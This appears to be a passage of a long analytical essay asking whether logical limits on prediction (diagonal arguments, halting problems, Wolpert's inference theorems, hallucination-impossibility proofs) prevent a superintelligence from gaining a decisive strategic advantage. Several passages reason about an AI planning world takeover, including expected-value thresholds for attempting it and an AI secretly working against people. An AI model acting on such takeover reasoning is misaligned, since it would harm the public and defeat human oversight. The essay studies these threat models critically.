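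Ismael's work on determinism makes this worry precise. Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position and motion of every particle and could therefore calculate the whole future. Suppose a universe obeys Newton's laws, and let C be everything that has happened in it up to noon. According to Ismael, C doesn't settle what happens a moment after noon, because we can describe another universe that contains all the events in C and also an extra body whose gravity changes what happens next. To derive the future, we need both C and the fact that C is *everything*. No observer inside the universe can establish that fact, because it could collect information forever without learning that there was none left to collect.

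Relativity also limits prediction. What happens here one second from now may depend on events happening now up to 300,000 kilometres away. Because nothing travels faster than light, no signal from those events can have reached us yet, so even a predictor with unlimited computing power would lack some of the evidence.

Ismael's argument shows that no mind inside the world can have a guarantee that it has overlooked nothing. This would refute the finite-knowledge reply if a decisive strategic advantage required such a guarantee, but there are several reasons to think it doesn't.

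An agent can have a decisive advantage without knowing it. If no rival has a counter-move, the advantage is decisive even if no one has proved it. Without proof, a cautious agent may hesitate, which could matter a great deal to its rivals, but the agent's power over them would be the same.

The demand that no counter-move exist is also too strong. It is enough for the agent that no rival will find one and carry it out in time. A counter-move that nobody thinks of is harmless, and so is one that takes two years to prepare when the contest lasts a month.

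The rivals, their moves and the time available are bounded as well. Only so many governments and companies have the means to resist, and each has limited money, material and staff. The speed of light, which prevents a predictor from having total information, also limits what can interfere, because nothing now more than a light-year away can reach the Earth within the next year. Bounds are similarly useful in chess, where a player can confirm checkmate by going through the opponent's few possible moves and finding that none gets the king out of check.

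But bounds are less useful when they are wide. A rival that chooses among ten actions each day for thirty days has 10³⁰ possible courses of action, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 30 trillion years. A planner can avoid most of this work by ruling out whole classes of moves together. If the rival has no fuel, for instance, the planner can ignore every move that requires driving its tanks. Chess players also know that their list of legal moves is complete, because the rules define it. Military planners have no such rules, so a planner in 1930 could have left out radar without knowing that anything was missing.

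The strongest answer to the objection is that an agent can act on high probability without certainty. Astronomers predict eclipses without proof that no unseen body is approaching the solar system, and they are right. Suppose a plan gains 100 units if it succeeds and loses 1,000 if it fails, while waiting gains nothing. If *p* is the chance of success, attempting the plan has an expected value of 100*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 10/11, or about 0.91. An agent that is 95 per cent sure of success should go ahead even though it can't rule out a counter-move.

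That answer assumes the agent has good grounds for its 95 per cent. For a repeatable task, it could get them by testing. If the real chance of failure were 9.1 per cent, 32 independent tests would all succeed less than one time in twenty, so 32 successes in a row would be fairly good evidence that the chance was lower. But nobody can make 32 independent attempts to take over the world. The agent could run simulations, but the simulated rivals would have only the moves the agent had thought of or its simulation could generate, so its estimate might be badly wrong in the cases that matter. The real rivals have the same difficulty judging whether their defences will hold.

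The reply also assumes that the contest ends. The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* requires a lasting advantage and sets no time limit. A dominant party with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown each year would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. It would also need new knowledge throughout, because its rivals would keep changing what they did. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that opponents who observe and react quickly can cancel out an intervention with much less intelligence than it took to design, unless the intervention reliably disables them. A victor that disarmed its rivals would face far fewer counter-moves, so it might need less knowledge after its victory.

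Premise 3 therefore holds if the advantage requires only a high probability of success, but not if it requires certainty, which no human power has ever had either.

### Finite truths that cost too much

Premise 4 is that nothing in the limits keeps an agent from the truths it needs, which doesn't guarantee that the agent can learn them. A truth may be finite, practically relevant and unaffected by Cantor's theorem but still be out of reach. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues against treating efficiency as a mere practical detail once we know a problem is computable. Whether White can force a win at chess is a computable question with a short answer, but answering it takes more computation than anyone can carry out.

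Turing described a program he had written for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its response to an untried number. Suppose such a program controlled the lock on an arsenal. The correct reply would be a single number of great practical relevance to a thief, but the thief would be unable to work it out for reasons unrelated to the limits on omniscience.

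Some people have based a general argument against powerful AI on this kind of difficulty, and Gwern reconstructs it in order to attack it. The argument is that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard, meaning that the work grows explosively with the size of the problem. Even the best agent can then solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, so its rewards are only slightly greater, and this makes little difference over time.

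Gwern rejects nearly every step. The theorems about hardness usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but an agent can often succeed with approximate answers or face easier cases. One famous hard problem is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With only 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ different routes. Yet Gwern reports an exact solution for 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. Chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and machines have beaten the best human players at both. Small advantages at many tasks can also add up to a large one, as they did in the eleven contests.

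An agent may also be able to change the problem. Brcic and Yampolskiy define an impossibility theorem as showing that a problem has no solution *as described*. A slightly different problem that serves the same purpose may still have one. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow barcodes on the floor. Gwern cites a remark attributed to John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes, and "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests asking a trustworthy AI for plans that don't rely on predicting anything unpredictable.

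The thief outside the arsenal has similar options. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency got around strong encryption, according to documents Edward Snowden leaked. The agency intercepted computers in the post and planted bugs in them, and it obtained private keys by theft or court order. The thief could likewise steal the program's text or bribe somebody to open the door.

These examples show that a proof of difficulty often leaves another way to reach the goal, but not that it always does. If a program is well guarded, a thief might find nothing to steal and nobody to bribe. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an article in an online reference work on AI, notes that nobody can decide in general whether programs halt, but people can still choose particular programs that do, or consider only computations that take fewer than a quadrillion steps. The article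 then gives the second law of thermodynamics as a similar limit that does bind, because it rules out perpetual-motion machines in the actual universe. An engineer can't get around it by settling for an approximate perpetual-motion machine.

Other truths can't be known until somebody does something physical. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI writes that a million fast AIs could soon design a new rocket, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Until the test, nobody knows whether the rocket works, even though that truth is finite and relevant.

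### The reply after amendment

Premise 4 can't be settled for all practically relevant truths at once. Different parts of a plan run into different obstacles:

| What a plan might require | Do the limits on omniscience prevent it? | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| The positions of enemy submarines | No | Weak signals and decoys |
| The next reply of a secret program | No | The cost of computation and the guards |
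| Whether a new rocket works | No | Building and testing it |
| What a rival will do after learning of the forecast | In some cases | The rival may change its mind |
| A method for predicting what any program will do, including the agent's own | Yes, if it must work for every program | Even for programs with little memory, the cost may be enormous |
| A high probability that no rival will find a counter-move in time | No | No independent trials to base it on |

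The amended reply is that the limits on omniscience prevent an agent from knowing some truths about the effects of its own answers and actions, but that a decisive strategic advantage remains possible if some workable plan does not depend on those truths. This is weaker than the original reply, which treated all the missed truths as irrelevant. Even so, anyone who thinks that logic rules the advantage out would have to show that *every* workable plan depends on a truth the agent cannot know, because if only some plans do, the agent can choose another. To show that a superintelligence would gain the advantage, someone would have to describe at least one plan and explain how the agent could learn everything the plan requires.

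## Diagonal limits on finite predictors and error-free machines

Diagonal arguments apply even to finite, practically relevant facts with only two possibilities. To get past a guard, for example, a thief may need to predict only whether the guard will turn left or right. A sequence of such turns, like a sequence of zeros and ones, is enough to build a diagonal argument.

### A predictor that is always wrong

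Suppose a program guesses each bit in a sequence before seeing it. It guesses whichever of 0 and 1 has appeared more often so far, or 1 if they are tied. We can construct a sequence that makes every guess wrong by working out each guess and writing the opposite bit.

| Bits so far | Zeros | Ones | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
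| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | **1** |

After every second bit, the sequence again has equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so the same two steps repeat forever and produce 0, 1, 0, 1. The pattern is simple, but the program gets every bit wrong. Guessing by coin toss would be right about half the time.

Another program predicts this sequence perfectly by guessing 0 first and then always guessing the opposite of the last bit. If we instead make each bit the opposite of this program's guess, we get 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on, which the majority rule predicts without a mistake. Each program can predict the sequence that defeats the other, just as each of Ismael's computers could answer the questions about the other computers' displays.

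Combining the two rules doesn't solve the problem. A new program could follow whichever rule has made fewer mistakes so far, and use the majority rule when they are tied. It would make at most one mistake on either of the sequences above, but it would get every bit wrong in the sequence made of the opposites of its guesses. That sequence begins 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and goes on in alternating blocks of three, a pattern that a child could also continue.

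### Every predictor has such a sequence

The computer scientist Shane Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the same can be done to any program. He considers idealised predictors, which are programs that take any finite string of bits and always return a guess about the next one, with as much time, memory and data as they need. A predictor can learn a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it, so that every guess is right from some point on, even if nobody knows when it has reached that point.

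Legg measures how complicated a sequence is by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The alternating sequence has very low complexity because one line of code can print it. A predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses.

For every predictor *p*, there is a computable sequence ω that *p* gets wrong at every step, and

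K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

where *c* is a constant that is the same for all predictors. To prove this, take the shortest program for *p* and add a few lines that run it on the bits so far, print the opposite of its guess, and repeat. The longer program prints ω, and *c* is the length of the added lines. So a simple predictor always fails on some simple sequence.

Guessing at random helps the predictor only a little. The program that writes the sequence can simulate the predictor many times, estimate which bit it is less likely to guess, and print that bit. The predictor will no longer be wrong every time, but its success rate won't be significantly better than a half.

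Simple predictors can still learn some very complicated sequences. A program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complicated its beginning. For any one computable sequence, some predictor gets every bit right, because it can contain the program that prints the sequence.

Legg then asks how complex a predictor must be to learn *every* sequence of complexity up to *n*. The answer is about *n*. The proof that it can't be much less takes three steps:

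1. Suppose *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*.
2. It can't learn the sequence that does the opposite of its guesses, so that sequence has a complexity greater than *n*.
3. That sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c, so K(p) is greater than n − c.

To show that about *n* bits are enough, Legg describes a predictor that stores *h*, the number of programs of at most *n* bits that print endless sequences. To guess the next bit after seeing *k* bits, it runs all programs of at most *n* bits side by side until *h* of them have printed *k* + 1 bits. It then picks one whose first *k* output bits match what it has seen and guesses that program's next output bit. Once *k* is large enough, only the programs that print endlessly get that far, and a match identifies the right sequence. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of at most *n* bits, so storing *h* takes only slightly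 more than *n* bits.

The proof shows that this predictor exists but not how to find *h*, and no general method for finding it exists. If a short program could calculate *h* from *n*, the predictor would need to store only *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. The predictor would then be much simpler than the three steps above allow.

Someone who had built such a predictor might also be unable to prove that it worked. Legg shows that any consistent formal system that can express the question has a complexity threshold. For levels above it, the system can't prove that any particular program learns every sequence up to such a level. Otherwise a short program could find such a predictor by searching through the system's proofs. That program would be a short description of the predictor, but predictors this general have no short description. Legg estimates that the threshold is around 1,000 bits,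 or about 125 characters of ordinary text. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

### What it takes to defeat a predictor

In Legg's recipe, the program that writes the sequence runs the predictor to get its guess for the next bit, then prints the opposite. Reversing a bit takes almost no extra computation, so the results still hold if we limit the time or memory that predictors and sequences may use. Any predictor that works within a time limit will fail on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to compute.

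So an opponent who wants to use the recipe against a superintelligence needs a copy of its program and a computer about as powerful as the AI's. A rival that had stolen the AI and owned a similar data centre might have both. People without such a computer couldn't do it. If the AI used 10¹⁸ operations for each guess, a person doing one operation a second would need about 30 billion years to work out the first bit.

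The majority rule in the example is easy to defeat partly because it needs little computation. Legg describes a short predictor that needs far more. It learns every sequence that some program can print using, from some point on, fewer than 2ⁿ steps for the *n*th bit. After seeing *n* bits, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts with the first one that matches those bits. By Legg's theorem, some sequence defeats it, but computing that sequence takes more than 2ⁿ steps per bit. The predictor is also impractical, since it takes about 4 trillion steps after seeing 20 bits and about 6 × 10⁶⁰ after seeing 100.

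A predictor that computes far more than its targets do is therefore safe from this recipe, but some opponents could still beat it. Someone who noticed that a program followed the majority rule could beat it by alternating, without running the program. Researchers have found such weaknesses in strong Go programs. An opponent might also learn the predictor's guess and then do something else.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

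Legg's predictors must always guess. A machine that may answer "don't know" can avoid every mistake by giving that answer every time, so a limit on such machines has to concern the questions they leave unanswered.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, define three properties people might want in an AI system. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain. A group of people trust it if they assume it is accurate. It is human-level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

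Let A be a system that checks whether programs always halt, and suppose for simplicity that A itself always finishes. The proof uses a short program, G, which does the following:

1. Ask A whether G always halts.
2. If A answers yes, loop forever.
3. If A gives any other answer, stop.

If A answered yes, G would loop forever and the answer would be false. So if A is accurate, it never answers yes, and G always reaches the third step and halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore conclude that G halts, but A can't give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that make random choices or sometimes run forever.

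The program *q* in the halting problem proof made its predictor give a wrong answer. G can't do this to A, because A can abstain, but an outsider then knows something that A can't output. The same construction works for almost any question about what programs do. For example, if A checks whether programs are harmless, somebody can write a program that does harm only if A has cleared it. If A is accurate, it can't clear this program, so the program is harmless.

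The result has a finite version, in which a program asks A whether it will halt within some number of steps, *T*. If A answers that it won't, the program halts at once. Otherwise it loops forever. A "yes" would therefore be false, and so would a "no" given early enough for the program to halt within *T* steps, so an accurate A that runs for fewer than about *T* steps has to answer "don't know". A person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program doesn't halt in time, because it halts only after A says it won't, and A is never wrong. A similar argument applies to whether a route leads from one point to another in a very large network.

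When the question is finite, the limit only delays the answer. If *T* is a trillion steps and A's computer takes a billion steps a second, A can't answer for nearly 17 minutes. After that, A can correctly say that the program didn't halt in time, and the program can no longer make that answer false.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to what they call calibrated systems. Such a system chooses its answers partly at random, and its probability of answering "halts" must be within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of halting. To defeat it, a program runs the system on the program's own text many times and estimates how often the answer is "halts". The program loops if the estimate is above a half and halts if it is below. If the system answers "halts" 80 per cent of the time, the program halts at most 1 per cent of the time, but calibration requires at least 55 per cent. If the system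 answers "halts" 20 per cent of the time, the program halts at least 99 per cent of the time, but calibration allows at most 45 per cent. To stay calibrated, the system must never answer "halts", even though the program almost always halts.

This standard is much stricter than ordinary calibration. Weather forecasters are calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain, even if they are badly wrong about particular days. Panigrahy and Sharan's system has to be nearly right about every program. A machine calibrated like a weather forecaster could give a bad answer about this one program and still be calibrated.

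### Which condition a superintelligence could drop

Perfect accuracy would be the easiest thing for a superintelligence to give up. Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with people, who often make false claims, and the stronger side in the eleven contests could lose several and still be ahead overall.

A superintelligence could also do without trust, which Panigrahy and Sharan define as an assumption that people make about a system. Its rivals' doubts would not make it less capable. If it needed people to rely on its advice, it would want their trust, but they could rely on it as they do on doctors, without assuming that it was never wrong.

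Or it could fail to be human-level in this unusually strict sense. The definition requires a system to match people on every problem they can solve, including problems designed around that system. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows such exceptions. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case, and that a limited system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that programs that refer to the AI may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general.

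As with Turing's oracles, improving the system doesn't remove the limit, because somebody could write another G for each new version. People would like a developer to promise a machine that never falls short of them and that they can assume is never wrong. The theorem counts against that promise, but a machine doesn't have to meet that standard to be dangerous.

The theorem resembles an older argument that machines can never match the human mind, which the philosopher John Lucas published in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed. They argued that for any given formal system, people can see the truth of a sentence that, by Gödel's theorem, the system can't prove, so the human mind can't be a machine that works by such a system. The standard answer is that people can see this only if they know that the system is consistent. They couldn't be sure of that for a system complicated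 enough to reproduce human reasoning, because they can't be certain that their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people surpass every machine, and the person in their proof has to assume that A is accurate. If A wrongly answers yes about G, then G loops forever and the person is wrong too. Somebody could also write a program that asked Lucas whether it would halt and then did the opposite, and his colleagues could predict it better than he could.

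### Must language models hallucinate?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Some researchers have argued that logic makes hallucination unavoidable. If they meant that such models must often be wrong about useful questions, this would seriously limit any superintelligence built from them.

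The claim goes back to *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli. In their formal world, the truth is a function that assigns one correct answer to every possible question. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it would answer at least one question incorrectly. They number all the models of some class, at every stage of training, and all possible questions. Then they use a diagonal argument, defining the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answer of the model with the same number. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

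If the correct answer to each question instead has to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. Model 5, for example, is wrong about question 5 and every question after it.

In this proof, Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers after they know what the models would output. If model 100 would answer "Paris" to question 100, they make some other answer correct, even if the question is about the capital of France. The proof shows that no model could learn the truth in every imaginable world. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because their formal world is part of it. This doesn't follow, since the real capital of France doesn't depend on a model's output. Only a few real questions resemble those in the proof, such as what Ismael's computer was about to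 display.

A version for models that choose their answers at random guarantees even less. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) defines each model's most likely answer to one question as wrong, so the model's chance of error on that question is at least 1 in N, where N is the number of possible answers. With a million possible answers, the guaranteed chance of error is one in a million.

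The halting problem gives a stronger result, because whether a program halts is a fixed fact that nobody can adjust. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, consider a model that must say yes or no to whether each program halts. If it were wrong about only finitely many programs, a programmer could list the correct answers for those in a table and use the model for the rest. Together, the table and the model would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

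That argument is sound, but Mohsin and colleagues go further and call hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional". They base this on their own version of the proof that every model on a list is wrong infinitely often, and their version contains an error. They use *k* mod (*k* + 1) to choose which model to contradict at question *k*, but this always equals *k*, so they contradict each model only once. Xu and colleagues' construction repairs the proof. Even with that repair, a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still be right about nearly all the questions people ask.

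### Abstaining instead of guessing

Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. If a machine may say "I don't know", logic does not force it to make mistakes, but it does limit how many questions the machine can answer.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura 2026) examines this limit for a consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. Such a theory proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest open. The paper shows that no machine that always responds can answer yes to every statement the theory proves and no to every statement it refutes, however it responds to the rest. We could use such a machine's answers to compute a set that contains all the provable statements and none of the refutable ones, and logicians have shown that no such set is computable. A machine that always responds and never makes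 a mistake must therefore abstain on infinitely many questions that the theory settles.

A machine with no time limit can do better. It can check the theory's proofs one by one until one proves or refutes the statement in question. It will correctly answer every question the theory settles, but it will run forever on the rest, and a person still waiting for an answer can't tell which kind of question it is working on.

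Some areas of mathematics don't have this problem. In Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, a machine can in principle answer every question correctly. But Xu and colleagues point out that the time this takes can grow as fast as 2 to the power of 2ᶜⁿ, where *n* is the length of the question and *c* is a constant. A language model that had to answer long questions of this kind quickly would still fail because it wouldn't have enough time.

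Another result about abstention is a theorem that Bastounis and colleagues published in 2024, described in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026). A system that reasons consistently and always answers must be wrong infinitely often on some kinds of problem, including some in basic arithmetic. The way to avoid this is to compute when to say "I don't know". The paper doesn't apply the theorem directly to present language models because it doesn't claim that they reason consistently enough to meet the theorem's conditions.

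### From infinitely many errors to an error rate

How often a machine is wrong depends on which questions people ask. Suppose the possible questions form an endless list, and people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A machine that is right about only the first 20 questions is wrong about infinitely many, but people ask those less than one time in a million.

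Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, use this point to answer Xu and colleagues. They prove that training a model to memorise answers can bring its probability of error as close to zero as desired, whatever the correct answers are. If the training data consist of correct answers to the kinds of questions users will ask, then with enough data the model will have seen almost every question likely to come up.

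The amount needed is enormous, since there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of twenty characters even if we count only lower-case letters and spaces. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend memorising as a practical method. Their theorem shows only that diagonal arguments can't explain why actual models make mistakes, so the explanation must lie in the data or the algorithms.

The theorem also assumes that the questions people ask will resemble the training data. Bowen Xu considers this unrealistic in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). He rejects the diagonal proofs, partly because real models handle only texts of limited length, of which there are finitely many. But he believes that errors are unavoidable, because any useful machine has to generalise from a limited past to a future that may be different. He cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which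 expected to be fed every day until the day it was slaughtered. This is David Hume's problem of induction, which applies to people as well. It implies that no method is infallible, but we can't infer from it how often any method will fail.

Karpowicz (2025) proves another theorem of this kind in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*. He treats the parts of a model as bidders who compete to influence its answer. When they compete over the same fact, the model can't meet four conditions at once, which include reporting its knowledge truthfully and adding no confidence beyond what the parts supplied. He defines hallucination as excess confidence, so a correct answer can count as a hallucination, and the theorem doesn't imply that any answer is false.

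Karpowicz reports one result that gives an error rate. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that a calibrated language model must hallucinate at least as often as the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appeared only once, the model would make up birthdays at least about a fifth of the time. The theorem is statistical and does not use a diagonal argument. It concerns what a model can learn from its training data, so a machine that could consult a register of births might do much better. Imamura mentions that common tests reward models for guessing when they are uncertain, which is another cause of errors and one that developers could remove.

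A model that can look things up is also outside the scope of Xu and colleagues' main theorem, as they acknowledge. Shi and colleagues compare looking things up to consulting one of Turing's oracles, but this exaggerates what a search engine can do. A search engine can find a recorded birthday, but it can't determine in general which programs halt.

A low error rate is less reassuring when an enemy chooses the questions. Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee covers questions that arise the same way as the training data, but an enemy can look for unusual ones. The machine in the example above was wrong less than once in a million times because people rarely asked anything beyond question 20. An enemy who discovered this could ask question 21 every time, and the machine would always be wrong.

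## Opponents who act against a prediction

An enemy who asks a machine to predict his own next move can change the right answer as well as choose the question. A counterpredictive agent is an agent or device that learns or computes a prediction of its own behaviour and does the opposite. The programs behind Legg's theorems were counterpredictive agents that needed as much computing power as the predictors they defeated, but an agent that is told the prediction needs almost none.

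### When the agent hears the prediction

Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes red when given the prediction "green", and green when given the prediction "red". A hobbyist could build one, and nothing in it is random. Yet any prediction given to the box will be wrong, because it makes the box flash the other color.

A faster computer would not help. To predict what the box will do, the predictor must first predict its own message to the box. If it expects to say "green", it works out that the box will flash red and changes the message to "red", which makes the box flash green. A bystander who overhears the message can predict the flash correctly by naming the other colour. The predictor could do the same in private, by telling the box "green" and writing "red" on a slip of paper that the box never sees.

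Most people respond to forecasts less abruptly than the box does, so even a published forecast can be right. Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. For each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50, some of her supporters stay at home and her share falls by half a point. A forecast of 60 would be wrong, because she would get only 55. But a forecast of *f* gives her 60 − 0.5(f − 50), which equals *f* when *f* is about 56.7, so a pollster who published that figure would be right. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, points out that adaptive control theory, a branch of engineering, refutes the general claim that a prediction can't allow for the effect of somebody learning it.

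Some forecasts make themselves true. If we ask a computer which word it is about to display, any word it displays is correct. Ismael observes that the computer can therefore choose the answer whose effects it prefers. A trusted forecaster of bank failures might be in the same position. If it predicts that a bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it predicts that the bank will survive, they leave their money in and it survives. Such a forecaster could decide which banks fail even if others understood banking just as well.

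An AI that was secretly working against people would have no reason to tell them what it expected them to do, so they couldn't respond to its predictions as the box does. But it would still have to act on its forecasts, and people might see what it did. If it expected the defenders to leave the north unguarded and sent its forces there, the defenders might notice the movement in time to reinforce the north, and acting on the forecast would have made it wrong.

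### When the agent has to compute the prediction

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that human behaviour could be unpredictable even in a deterministic world. Karl Popper had earlier made a similar point about classical physics. In one of Scriven's versions, which Ismael summarises, the predictor keeps its prediction secret, but secrecy doesn't protect it because the other agent, the avoider, has the same information, works through the same calculation and does the opposite of the result.

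David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the predictor and the avoider can't both have the time they need. Suppose each must run the other's whole calculation and then take one more step. If the predictor computes for *p* steps and the avoider for *a* steps, the predictor needs p ≥ a + 1 and the avoider needs a ≥ p + 1. No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions, because giving either one more time increases the time the other needs. Scriven had assumed that both could have enough.

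If the predictor can run a million steps of computation and the avoider only a thousand, the avoider can't finish repeating the predictor's calculation. It has to choose in some other way, perhaps by going left whenever it runs out of time, and the predictor can work that out. If the avoider has the million steps instead, it can finish the calculation and do the opposite of what was predicted. Having more computing power is therefore usually an advantage, though a side that finds a shortcut may need much less.

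| | The agent hears the prediction | The agent has to compute the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent needs | The message | The predictor's program and data, and enough computing time |
| Does a faster predictor do better? | No | Yes |
| Does it help to keep the prediction secret? | Yes | No, but it helps to hide the program or the data |
| Who could defeat a superintelligence this way? | Almost anyone it had to tell | A rival with similar resources |

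### Rivals who predict each other

David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, proved limits on prediction that don't depend on computing time at all. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, begins with the set U of all the histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. In a history *u*, X(u) is the device's setup, which includes the question somebody has put to it, and Y(u) is its conclusion, either yes or no. The device can infer a quantity Γ, such as tomorrow's weather, if for every possible value γ it has a setup *x* such that

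in every history u with X(u) = x, Y(u) is yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

A weather computer meets Wolpert's definition of weak inference if somebody can set it up to answer either "Will it be cloudy?" or "Will it be clear?" and the laws of physics guarantee that it answers whichever question it is set up for correctly. The definition doesn't depend on how the device works or when it answers, so it also covers instruments that observe the present and records of the past.

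Wolpert's first theorem about Laplace's demon, as the intellect Laplace imagined is usually called, is that every device fails to infer something. In the proof, the device has to say whether its own conclusion will be no, which is much like the question Ismael's computer could not answer. The theorem would hold even if the device could solve the halting problem or send signals faster than light. It would also hold if the device answered after the event, or if somebody had already put the right answer into its program. Adding a second demon to cover the first one's failures, and an overseer to choose between them, would not remove the limit, because the three together make up one larger device, which has its own question that it cannot answer.

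Under the second theorem, two devices cannot infer each other if they are distinguishable, meaning that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. In Wolpert's example, we ask Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and Alice whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes".

| Bob thinks | Alice thinks | Bob is | Alice is |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | right | **wrong** |
| yes | no | **wrong** | right |
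| no | yes | **wrong** | right |
| no | no | right | **wrong** |

In every row, exactly one of them is right. Making Alice cleverer can make her right more often, but it can't make both of them right in the same row.

Strong inference is a more demanding relation, similar to one computer's ability to simulate another on any input. Suppose we pick any setup of a second device and either question about its conclusion ("Is it yes?" or "Is it no?"). The first device strongly infers the second if it always has a setup of its own that forces the second into the chosen setup and guarantees a correct answer to the question. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable.

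Wolpert concludes from this that no universe can contain more than one strong inference device, meaning one that strongly infers all the other devices and weakly infers every quantity under consideration. He jokingly calls this part of a "monotheism theorem". The theorem doesn't show that such a device exists. Even if one did, it might be unable to infer all the others at once. It could also be a strong inference device only for a moment, because its later self would count as another device. It would need infinitely many possible setups, which no machine with a finite memory could have.

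The second theorem means that at most one of two rival superintelligences could be certain of predicting whatever the other concluded, and perhaps neither could. The theorem rules out mutual inference, so it doesn't stop a superintelligence from inferring humans' conclusions if they can't infer the superintelligence's. If the superintelligence could infer theirs, the humans would also be worse off in Wolpert's terms. He proves that when one device can infer a second, and the second is distinguishable from the first and doesn't simply copy or reverse its conclusions, there are at least three different yes-or-no quantities that the second can't infer.

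All these theorems are about guaranteed correctness, and they are much less limiting if high accuracy is enough. Wolpert shows that two distinguishable devices can each infer the other with accuracy as close to perfect as we like, provided some setups are very rare. If we nearly always ask both Bob and Alice whether the other is thinking "yes", they can nearly always be right by thinking the same thing. The pair of questions they can't both answer correctly can still come up, but it rarely does.

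A stricter limit applies if the two setups are statistically independent and each device is equally likely to face either question. If accuracy is measured on a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect), the product of the two devices' accuracies is at most 1/4. Each device could score 1/2, for example, by always answering one question correctly and guessing at the other, which would make three-quarters of its answers right. A superintelligence that could foresee three-quarters of a rival's decisions would still have many correct predictions to act on.

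### Matching pennies

Bob and Alice's table also describes matching pennies, a game in which two players turn a penny heads or tails up at the same moment. One player wins if the pennies match, and the other wins if they don't. In 2001, the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young used this game in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* to study whether perfectly rational players can learn to predict each other. They first suppose that the loser pays a dollar and that both players care only about money. The game then has one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. In this equilibrium, both choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Neither can predict which side the other will show next, but each can correctly predict that the chance of heads is one half.

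Foster and Young then replace the dollar with snacks. If both pennies are heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both are tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A plays heads and B plays tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A plays tails and B plays heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes any of these.

For example, let B value the coke at 1.03 and the chips at 0.97, and let buying the cone cost B 1.01 and the shake 0.98. If B thinks that A will play heads with probability *p*, B's expected payoffs are

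heads: −1.01p + 0.97(1 − p)
tails: 1.03p − 0.98(1 − p)

These are equal only when *p* is exactly 195/399, or about 0.4887. If B's forecast is 0.489, tails is better by about a thousandth of a unit, so a perfectly rational B will certainly play tails. A wants the pennies to match, so if A predicts this, A will also play tails, and B's forecast that A would play heads almost half the time will be badly wrong.

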